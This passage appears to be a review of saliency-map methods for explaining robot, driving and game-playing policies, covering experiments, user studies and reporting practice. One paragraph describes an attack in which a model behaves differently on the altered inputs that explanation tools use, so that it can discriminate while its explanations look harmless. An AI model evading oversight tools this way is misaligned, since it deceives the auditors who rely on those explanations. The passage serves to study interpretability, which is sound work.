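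"Exploratory Not Explanatory" (Atrey et al., 2020) uses Toybox, a version of several Atari games whose state researchers can set directly, to test three claims about agents' behavior drawn from saliency maps. Moving an object in Toybox produces a properly drawn frame, unlike blurring part of one. The paper covers gradient, blur and object-masking maps, but not integrated-gradients maps.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to clear a wall of bricks. Maps often highlight a tunnel that the agent has opened in the wall, and a popular explanation is that agents learn to aim at tunnels. If so, the highlight should follow the tunnel when the whole wall shifts sideways, but the highlight became stronger when the wall moved right and weaker when it moved left. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not produce a mirror image of the original pattern.

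This is good evidence against a general ability to recognise tunnels, but the agent might still aim at tunnels in the places where it usually makes them. The experiment measured how the maps changed, not where the agent sent the ball.

In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues altered the display in four ways, including freezing it and replacing it with random numbers at intervals. The agent earned less reward, usually because it died early, so the display did affect the agent, as the maps indicated.

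But the strength of the highlight, or saliency, was a poor predictor of how much an alteration harmed the agent. Saliency hardly changed under any of the four alterations, although some did much more harm than others. Across the three kinds of map, the correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward was at most 0.29, so saliency accounted for at most about 8% of the variation in the change in reward. Even that correlation may be partly an artefact, because the researchers set saliency to zero once the agent died, which is also when its reward stopped growing.

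The third claim, that the agent identifies nearby enemies, was based on enemies seeming more salient when they were close to the player. Over 1,000 frames, object-masking maps showed no consistent relation between distance and saliency. Blur maps showed a weak relation in the expected direction for all five enemies, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32, so the paper's conclusion that there was no correlation is slightly too strong. When the researchers moved the enemies themselves, only one of the five showed a statistically significant correlation in the blur maps, at −0.13.

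Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring hypotheses but cannot establish explanations on their own. The Amidar result supports both points, since the maps pointed to a real dependence but gave little information about its consequences.

### A harmful distractor with a faint highlight

Dai and colleagues found a more practical mismatch in their study of robot arms. They added a distractor, a cube with the same red colour and width as the ball that the arm had to reach. None of the policies had been trained with distractors. The table shows how strongly the occlusion maps highlighted the cube and how often the arm reached the ball.

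| Arm and training | Joint readings | Saliency on cube | Success without cube | Success with cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaco, standard visuals | no | large | 99.5% | 27.4% |
| Jaco, standard visuals | yes | minimal | 99.5% | 25.8% |
| Fetch, randomised visuals | no | none visible | 98.3% | 91.3% |
| Fetch, randomised visuals | yes | visible | 99.7% | 96.3% |

Both Jaco policies lost more than 70 percentage points, although the cube barely showed up in one policy's map. An engineer who relied on that map would have missed a serious fault.

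The success rates are averages over five trained networks, while each map comes from the best network of its kind. This difference doesn't explain the Jaco result, because when Dai and colleagues tested only the best networks, with the cube in nine different positions, the two Jaco policies succeeded just 18% and 20% of the time.

The Fetch policies show the opposite mismatch: the policy with visible saliency on the cube lost less performance. This evidence is much weaker, because the two drops differ by only 3.6 points, which is within the reported uncertainty, and the best Fetch networks did equally badly in the nine-position test, at 50% and 49%.

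Dai and colleagues did not determine why the second Jaco map was so faint. The policy's memory may already have held the cube's position, as may have happened with the ball in Pong. Small deflections could also add up over an episode, as in the lane example. The arm had only 20 steps to get within 10 centimetres of the ball.

### Background saliency and success rates

Many maps taken together can still carry information about whether the task succeeds. Zhang and colleagues tested this with ISS, their random-masking score. The simulator labelled each part of the image as robot, task-relevant object or support, or nuisance, which includes walls, reflections and distractors that play no physical part in the task.

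Tasks with more background saliency had clearly lower success rates. Background saliency was measured as the share of a map's top 10% of scores that fell on nuisance regions. Across 41 tasks, this share had a correlation of −0.77 with the success rate of one policy, π0.5. The policy attempted each task 25 times under each of five random seeds, which gives 205 data points, one for each task and seed.

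This is the best evidence so far that a pixel map can help predict outcomes, but the exact figure needs some caution because Zhang and colleagues tried five cut-offs and emphasized the one with the strongest correlation. The five points for each task also aren't independent. If we treat the 41 tasks as the sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.87 to −0.61, which is wide but still far from zero.

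A more serious problem is that the tasks differ in other ways. The policy succeeded 59% of the time on the 18 tasks it had trained on and 24% of the time on the 23 new ones. Unfamiliar tasks could make the policy both more sensitive to the background and worse at moving the arm, without the sensitivity causing the poor arm control. Tasks with small objects also have more background in the image, so even a random map would give them a higher nuisance share. It would help to know the correlation among the new tasks alone, adjusted for background size.

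Zhang and colleagues compared ISS only with the model's attention scores and the size of its internal vectors for image patches (token norms), so the result also doesn't show that ISS predicts success better than gradient or IG maps would. In one comparison, they altered the background and checked whether larger changes in the map went along with larger changes in the action. The correlations were 0.64 to 0.78 for ISS, 0.49 to 0.64 for attention and 0.33 to 0.47 for token norms. ISS has a built-in advantage here because it measures changes in the action.

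### Scoring inputs by success

Kim and Park avoid the gap between commands and outcomes by using task success as the explained output. Their method, *IMPACT-VLA*, scores whole inputs in each phase of a task rather than pixels, and works as follows:

1. Record one successful run and divide it into phases at the points where the robot's movements change markedly.
2. Treat each input in each phase as a separate block.
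3. Replace every block with an uninformative substitute, such as an average image, and run the task from its original starting state.
4. Restore the blocks one at a time in random order, rerunning the whole task after each step and recording whether it succeeds.
5. Repeat this for 128 random orders and average the change in success that each block produces.

The robot receives new camera images in every run, so the effects of an early error carry over into later phases. Scoring takes a lot of computing because, with 12 to 24 blocks, one set of scores requires 1,664 to 3,200 complete runs of a task.

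Kim and Park then checked the rankings with closed-loop deletion and insertion tests. Deletion replaced the one to five highest-ranked blocks and measured how much success fell, so a higher deletion score is better. Insertion kept only those blocks and measured how much success remained.

| How the blocks were ranked | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| *IMPACT-VLA* | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Loss of success when one block is replaced | 0.780 | 0.017 |
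| Immediate change in the action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Random order | 0.278 | 0.005 |

Ranking blocks by the immediate change in the action, which is close to what an occlusion map measures, did worse than *IMPACT-VLA* on both tests. The 95% intervals for the two deletion scores overlap (0.746 to 0.861 and 0.548 to 0.777), but comparing the methods task by task shows a clear difference. Still, ranking by immediate change scored about three quarters of the way from a random ranking to *IMPACT-VLA*, so an input that strongly affects the next action is often one the task depends on.

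Replacing one block at a time and measuring success did almost as well on deletion as the full method, with no clear difference between them. Most of the improvement on deletion seems to come from measuring success in closed loop, with little from averaging over random orders. Averaging does help on insertion, but all the insertion scores are low because a robot with most of its inputs replaced rarely succeeds. The comparison also favours the two success-based rankings, because the tests measure success too and use the same substitutes.

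These experiments also show that a later input can make up for the loss of an earlier one. Kim and Park looked at pairs of blocks in which the later one seemed to back up the earlier one. When they replaced the earlier block, the average deviation of the robot's hand from its original path rose from 2.4 to 10.5 centimetres. In 62.5% of the cases they tested, the later input helped to rescue the task without bringing the hand back to that path. A large change in the robot's movements therefore doesn't always mean the task will fail.

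### Masking with controls

A test that takes less work is to mask the highlighted region throughout a task and count the successes. But a drop in success could just mean that the mask itself disrupted the policy. *See like a Robot* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) added two control masks to account for this.

The policy receives ordinary camera images and pointmaps, image-shaped arrays that store each pixel's three-dimensional position relative to the robot's hand. The gradient of the predicted hand movement with respect to the pointmap was concentrated on the target object, while the gradient with respect to the camera image was more spread out.

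They then ran eight pick-and-place tasks with the positions of the target and the robot hidden in the pointmap and the camera image unchanged. In one control, they moved the same mask to an irrelevant part of the scene, and in the other, they hid the same number of scattered pixels.

| Mask on the pointmap | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 52.9% |
| Target object and robot | 42.1% |
| Same mask, moved elsewhere | 51.5% |
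| Same number of random pixels | 52.5% |

Only the mask over the target and robot had a substantial effect. If each condition had 1,200 runs, as in the paper's main simulation tests, the standard error of a difference is about 2 points, so the drop of 10.8 points is much larger than chance would explain. The shifted mask is a stricter control than the scattered holes because it hides a connected area, while scattered holes leave neighbouring pixels from which the policy can infer the missing positions.

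The mask value was also a good choice because it had marked missing depth readings during training, which made it less unfamiliar to the policy than a black patch would be. Success probably stayed above 40% because the object was still visible in the camera image. A comparable policy without a pointmap succeeded 45.2% of the time on the same group of tasks, so the mask seems to have removed the pointmap's whole benefit.

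The experiment supports the claim that the policy needs the positions of the target and the robot. Because the mask covered both together, the experiment doesn't fully confirm the gradient map, which mainly highlighted the target. Masking each separately would settle whether the map is right.

The results of closed-loop masking still depend on what replaces the masked pixels. *VLA-Trace* (2026) reports success rates for vision-language-action models on ten simulated tasks with parts of the camera image masked. In one set of results, success averaged 43% when the robot was replaced with background, 83% when it was blacked out and 96% when it was reduced to a coarse mosaic. Blacking out or pixelating the robot still shows where the arm is, which may explain the difference. Averages can also hide individual tasks that depend on the masked region. With the background masked, average success was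 about 89%, but success on one of the ten tasks was only 34 to 36%.

### Which claims need which tests

A map by itself supports claims only about one output in one frame and, for IG and occlusion, one baseline or fill. For example, an occlusion map can show that covering the left lane line with asphalt changes the steering command for that frame by 3 degrees. Broader claims need the tests in the table.

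| Claim | Further test |
|---|---|
| The policy responds to the object, not just to those pixels | Move, remove or recolour the object in the scene and check that the command changes as predicted |
| The policy has learned a general strategy | State the expected behaviour in advance, then test it with the object in new positions and mirrored scenes |
| The task depends on the region | Mask the region throughout closed-loop runs, with a shifted mask of the same size as a control, and repeat with another fill |
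| The policy ignores the region | Mask it together with possible substitutes, and add distractors there in closed loop |
| A score based on maps predicts failure | Fix the score and its cut-off, then test them on new tasks and compare them with simple predictors such as task familiarity |

A closed-loop test needs about 400 runs per condition to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a drop in success rate from 50% to 40%. That is feasible in a simulator but slow on a real robot. Ten runs per condition would usually be enough to detect a collapse like that of the Jaco policies.

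## Which method suits which use?

The choice between a gradient map, integrated gradients (IG) and occlusion depends mainly on what someone wants to know about the policy, then on their access to it and the time they have. The table compares the methods for explaining a single output.

| Method | Question answered | Access needed | Policy runs per map | Settings to choose | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
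| Gradient | How does the command respond to tiny pixel changes? | Network weights and a backward pass | 1 forward, 1 backward | Signed or absolute values | Blank where the policy is saturated; speckled elsewhere |
| IG | Which pixels account for the difference from the command for a baseline image? | Network weights and a backward pass | Usually 20 to 300 forward and backward | Baseline, number of steps | No score for pixels that match the baseline |
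| Occlusion, sliding patch | How does the command change if something covers a region? | Inputs and outputs | 170 for a 64-by-64 frame and a stride of 5 | Patch size, stride, fill | Misses redundant cues; the policy may react to the fill |
| Occlusion, chosen objects | Does this object affect the command? | Inputs, outputs and an outline of each object | 1 per object, plus 1 | Outline, fill | Misses anything nobody thought to cover |
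| Random masks | Which regions matter when others are hidden too? | Inputs and outputs | 100 to 8,000 | Number of masks, share hidden, fill | Sampling noise; heavily altered images |

### Sensor noise and small attacks

The gradient is the right choice for very small changes to the image. Suppose a camera adds independent noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ to every pixel value, or an attacker can change every value by at most $\varepsilon$. With $g_i$ as the gradient for value $i$, the first-order approximation gives

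$$\text{jitter in the command}\approx\sigma\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2},\qquad \text{largest change by an attacker}\approx\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|.$$

If the steering gradient is 0.0002 degrees per grey level, positive or negative, for each of the 12,288 values in a 64-by-64 colour frame, noise of 2 grey levels makes the steering jitter by about 0.04 degrees. An attacker who changes every value by 2 grey levels can shift the steering by about 4.9 degrees by choosing the direction of each change so that all the small effects add up. The effect of an exposure change that brightens every value equally depends on the signed sum of the gradients, in which many of them cancel.

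These formulas need the raw gradient, since smoothing changes the sums. Running the policy on about 100 noisy copies of the frame is a useful check on the predicted jitter. If the measured jitter is very different, the gradient doesn't predict the policy's response accurately over the range of real camera noise.

Gradient maps are easy to manipulate. Sarpong and Commey summarise work by Ghorbani, Dombrowski and their colleagues, who found that tiny changes to an image can substantially alter a network's gradient map while barely changing its prediction. A normal-looking map is therefore no evidence that a frame is untampered.

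### Commands relative to a reference scene

IG suits questions that compare two cases, such as why a car slows down at a junction today when it drove straight through yesterday. Yesterday's frame, taken from the same position, is a natural baseline, and the scores add up to the difference between the two commands. Without such a frame, the baseline is harder to choose. Sarpong and Commey consider an all-zeros baseline almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or average image.

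XPeng's Foundation Model Team (2026), in *TuringPAI*, applied IG to a seven-camera driving model that plans the car's path for the next 6 seconds as 72 points. The team had compressed the visual information that reaches the model's language component and wanted to know whether the compressed version used the same cues as the original. In a daytime left turn, the maps of both versions highlighted the car ahead, a cyclist and a pedestrian. In a night scene, both highlighted the traffic signal and parts of the vehicle in front, with weaker scores in the dark surroundings.

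IG was a defensible choice for this comparison, but the maps are weak evidence. The team judged them by eye in seven published scenes and did not state the baseline, the number of steps or how it reduced the car's path to a single number. If the baseline was black, IG would give dark surroundings low scores at night even if the model relied on them. If the number was the sum of all the path's coordinates, the maps would mostly explain speed, because at 15 metres per second the car travels 90 metres in 6 seconds, while a lane change moves it sideways by only three or four metres. Separate maps for the sideways position and the distance travelled after 2 seconds would be easier to interpret.

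The maps also cover only the last of four input frames, although the compressed version has to carry information from the earlier frames too. The team could have answered its question more directly by removing the cyclist from all four frames and measuring how far each version's planned path moved.

### Does an object drive the command?

Occlusion suits this question best because it makes the change the question describes. The fill should show what would plausibly be there without the object, such as asphalt behind a traffic cone or bare table behind a cup. A same-sized patch over an irrelevant region serves as a control.

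Measuring the share of the action score's gradient that falls on the object being handled is a sensible way to compare two versions of a policy over many frames, because each map needs only one backward pass. Zhao and colleagues used this measure to test whether STAR, their modification to the robot policy π0.5, made the robot's action depend more on that object. The share rose on all five groups of test tasks.

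A bigger gradient share on the object was a poor guide to whether the robot would do better. The success rate rose from 6.8% to 18.8% on one group and by 0.8 percentage points on another, but fell by 0.2 to 2 points on the other three. If both versions had 500 runs per group, as the modified one did, chance could easily explain every change except the largest.

Their masking test came closer to answering the question, and it used scattered pixels and a background rectangle as controls. The response to masking the object rose by 55%, but the ratios they report imply a rise of about 42% for the stronger control. Most of the increase therefore seems to be a general rise in sensitivity to masking. Measuring the change in the action itself, not in an internal representation, would have been better still.

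The study also gives a reason not to use attention maps as a substitute, even though the model already computes them. These maps show how strongly the model weights each part of the image internally. They looked almost the same before and after the modification, although the gradients and the masking results had both changed.

*Visual Diagnostics for Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Development* (Luo, Green and colleagues, 2018) is an early example for a flying robot. They trained three policies to steer a simulated drone into cubes by choosing left, forward or right. One policy collected almost every cube, one had barely trained, and one never turned left. They made their maps with Grad-CAM rather than pixel gradients. The nearest cube was brightest for the successful policy. The horizon was brightest for the policy that never turned left, and a cube on the left had no visible effect.

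Grad-CAM was a reasonable tool for a quick look, but a simple count of the drone's actions would have exposed this fault. The maps also didn't show whether the policy failed to detect cubes on the left or detected them without turning. Luo and colleagues also used a tool that generates an image to make a chosen action as likely as possible, and its results suggested that the policy detected the cubes but didn't turn. The image for "left" showed a weak response to an obstacle on the left, but "forward" still dominated. They traced the problem to early successes with the other two actions and fixed it by making the policy learn more slowly. Mirroring the scene and comparing the action probabilities would have tested the diagnosis directly.

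### Policies without usable gradients

Occlusion and random masks work when a supplier provides only a policy's commands, with no access to the network. They also work if the version that runs on a vehicle rounds its internal values to save time, even though the exact derivative of a rounding step is zero almost everywhere.

Estimating the gradient by changing one pixel value at a time is a poor substitute for computing it directly. It takes 12,288 extra runs of the policy for a 64-by-64 colour frame, and if the policy reports its steering to the nearest 0.1 degrees, rounding usually hides an effect of 0.002 degrees.

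Another option is to compute the gradient on the original network before compression. Whether this is safe depends on how closely the outputs of the two versions agree. For the vision-language part of XPeng's driving model, *TuringPAI* reports an average cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) of 0.998 between the original's outputs and those of the version chosen for the car. Another fast version had a similarity of only 0.68. A map of the original would be a reasonable guide to the first version but not to the second. Policies distilled to have clean gradients also need their outputs compared with the original's.

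Some robot policies start from random noise when they generate an action, so two runs on the same frame give different commands. The runs with and without a covered region should use the same random seed, or the map will include this variation.

Occlusion is less reliable if the supplier wants to hide how the model behaves. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack by Slack and colleagues on LIME and SHAP, two explanation methods that, like occlusion, query a model with altered inputs. The attacked model can discriminate on ordinary data and still get harmless-looking explanations, because it behaves differently on the unusual inputs these methods use. Filling the occluded regions with realistic content makes this attack harder, and physically changing the scene makes it harder still.

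### Maps during operation

Live maps have to share computing time with the policy. The vision-language part of XPeng's model takes 69.8 milliseconds on the car's chip, and a new path is due every 83.3 milliseconds. At that speed, the forward passes alone for a 50-step IG map would take 3.5 seconds, or about 42 planning cycles, and a car travelling at 15 metres per second would move about 52 metres in that time. Occlusion with 169 patch positions in each of the seven cameras would take more than 80 seconds. Random-mask maps of robot policies are also too slow for live use.

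Of the three, only a gradient map could plausibly be fast enough to run alongside the policy. But a backward pass usually takes at least as long as a forward pass, so it would not fit into the remaining 13.5 milliseconds. A second chip could compute a map every few frames, though recording the frames and making the maps afterwards is usually simpler.

A pixel map may be unnecessary if the aim is to warn of a failure. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) monitor the policy's internal activity instead. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits this activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They link the features to the robot's position, movement and surroundings, and learn from successful and failed runs how the features behave before a failure. Software can act on the resulting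 warning signal, whereas a person has to interpret a saliency map.

### Explaining a policy to operators

User studies give only modest support for showing maps to non-experts. The most detailed study, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), divided 124 people without AI training into four groups. One group saw only the game and the agent's actions, one also saw saliency maps, one also saw bars with the agent's predictions for each type of reward, and one saw both maps and bars. At each of 14 decision points, participants predicted which object the agent would attack before they saw its choice and any explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

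| Comparison of description scores | p-value |
|---|---|
| Maps and bars against neither | 0.005 |
| Everyone who saw bars against everyone who did not | 0.012 |
| Everyone who saw maps against everyone who did not | 0.086 |

Only the group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with neither. Anderson and colleagues suggest that maps had a distinct benefit, because 10 of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when close to death had seen maps. But about half of all participants saw maps, so 10 or more of those 15 would have seen them by chance about 15% of the time. Predictions varied widely between decision points, and no group appeared to improve over the session.

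The study also shows how much wording matters. The researchers told participants that the maps were like "where the eyeballs of the AI fall", but the maps showed how the agent's reward predictions changed when software altered an object, for example by turning a friend into an enemy. A caption that describes the alteration would be more accurate and only slightly longer.

*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) tested object-masking maps of a Pac-Man agent and found them as helpful as plain screenshots for predicting the agent's behaviour. Many of the agent's moves were probably easy to guess from the screen, which leaves little room for a map to help. The paper suggests identifying situations in which screenshots are not enough and testing maps there.

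Maps did better when the agent's fault involved one fixed part of the image. Greydanus and colleagues added "hint pixels" to the top of each game frame, encoding an expert agent's most likely move, and trained an agent that could rely on them. With saliency maps, 67.7% of non-experts spotted that the agent used the hints. This case is unusually easy because a highlight on a strip that has no role in the game is obviously suspicious.

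A poor map can also hurt performance. In the chess study by Puri and colleagues, players solved fewer puzzles with two of the three kinds of map than with no map. These experiments measured description, prediction, fault-spotting and puzzle solving, so they don't show whether a map helps an operator correct a robot in time.

Operators may also trust the wrong policy because its map looks sensible. *Enhancing Visual Domain Robustness in Behaviour Cloning via Saliency-Guided Augmentation* (2026) compares robot policies trained to imitate demonstrations. Two policies that use earlier observations coped better with changed backgrounds than one that uses only the current observation. In the paper's examples, however, the maps for those two policies were harder to interpret and sometimes highlighted details that seemed trivial.

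An operator probably doesn't need a full map. One tested statement, such as "without the reflection, the car would steer 1.8 degrees less to the right", is easier to act on. It also helps to show the policy's certainty, as Luo and colleagues did with a small symbol for the probability of each action.

### A lane-keeping policy that fails at dusk

Suppose a policy stays in its lane by day but drifts to the right at dusk on one straight stretch of road. The procedure below starts with maps that are quick to compute and moves on to tests that take more work. All the figures are invented.

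**1. Choosing the output to explain.** The engineer chooses the steering angle before any limit is applied, in degrees, with left as positive. The frame should come from just before the drift begins, because later commands also depend on the car's changed position. The policy outputs −3.0 degrees for this frame and 0 for a daytime frame from the same spot.

**2. Gradient maps.** Each frame needs only one backward pass, so mapping the whole stretch is quick. If camera noise rises to 4 grey levels at dusk and the square root of the summed squared gradients is 0.1 degrees per grey level, the predicted jitter is 0.4 degrees, which is too small to explain a steady 3-degree error. Adding the same noise to the daytime frame confirms that noise is not the cause if the command stays near 0. The maps also show high sensitivity along the guard rail on the right, where a street lamp is reflected.

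**3. Comparing IG under two baselines.** With the daytime frame as the baseline, IG shows what changed between day and dusk. With a heavily blurred copy of the dusk frame, for which the policy outputs −0.5 degrees, IG shows what the visible detail contributes at dusk.

| Region | Daytime baseline | Blurred dusk baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Left lane line | −1.6 | +0.4 |
| Right lane line | +0.3 | −0.8 |
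| Reflection on the guard rail | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| Everything else | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Total | −3.0 | −2.5 |

The reflection steers the car to the right under both baselines. The left line's score changes sign between the baselines, but the two values are compatible because the less visible line still steers the car slightly left, though much less than the bright line did by day.

**4. Occluding the suspected regions.** Replacing the reflection with unlit rail changes the command from −3.0 to −1.2 degrees, while the same patch elsewhere on the rail changes it by only 0.1 degrees. Covering the faint left line with asphalt has little effect because the line is already barely visible, so testing the effect of fading requires restoring the line to its daytime brightness. This brings the command to −1.5 degrees, and also replacing the reflection brings it to 0.1 degrees.

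If integrated gradients and occlusion disagree about a region, Sarpong and Commey recommend first checking that both explain the same output at the same level of detail, then comparing their references, and then repeating each with more computation.

**5. Changing the scene and rerunning.** In a simulator, the engineer drives the stretch at dusk with and without the reflection, and with worn and fresh lines, and counts how often the car leaves its lane. The engineer should make predictions before running these tests. If the diagnosis is right, a reflection on the left should pull the car left, and a bright reflection should cause some drift even by day. Making more maps can't replace this step. In the survey by *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, three claims came with further evidence, but for one of them that evidence was only more maps from more runs of the game.

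If the car still leaves its lane about as often without the reflection and with fresh lines, the maps have explained one command but not the failure, and the engineer should return to step 1 with other frames.

### What to report with a map

Sarpong and Commey suggest a ten-item checklist for reporting attribution results, which is not an agreed standard. It covers the question (model, explained output, features and baseline), the method (how inputs are altered, the path or sampling, known mathematical properties and numerical error) and the evidence (a check with randomised weights or labels, tests of faithfulness and stability, and known weaknesses). Their example for an image classifier takes only a few lines and specifies a baseline blurred with a standard deviation of 30 pixels and 200 IG steps, with an error below 1% relative to 2,000 steps.

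For a control policy, others also need to know:

- which part of the command the map explains, with its sign and unit, and whether the value comes before or after any limit;
- how the researchers chose the frames, and how many frames and separately trained policies they examined;
- the values of joint readings, memory and other cameras during the altered runs, and the random seed;
- the baseline or fill as an image file, along with the policy's command for the baseline;
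- the patch size, stride or number of masks;
- how the scores became a picture, including the treatment of signs and colour channels, any clipping, and whether the frames share a scale.

Papers can easily leave out how many frames and policies they examined, and the number is often small. Beylier and colleagues note that studies of game agents typically make maps for one trained agent in a few situations and interpret them by eye. Publishing the array of scores along with the picture lets others add up the scores by region or compare them with another method.

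For the dusk example, a sufficient caption for the first IG map might read: "The map explains the raw steering angle in degrees, with left positive. The input is one dusk frame, chosen because it is the last before the drift. The baseline is a daytime frame from the same position, for which the steering command is 0. We used 200 steps, and the attributions sum to within 1% of −3.0. Scores are signed and summed over colour channels and regions, without clipping."
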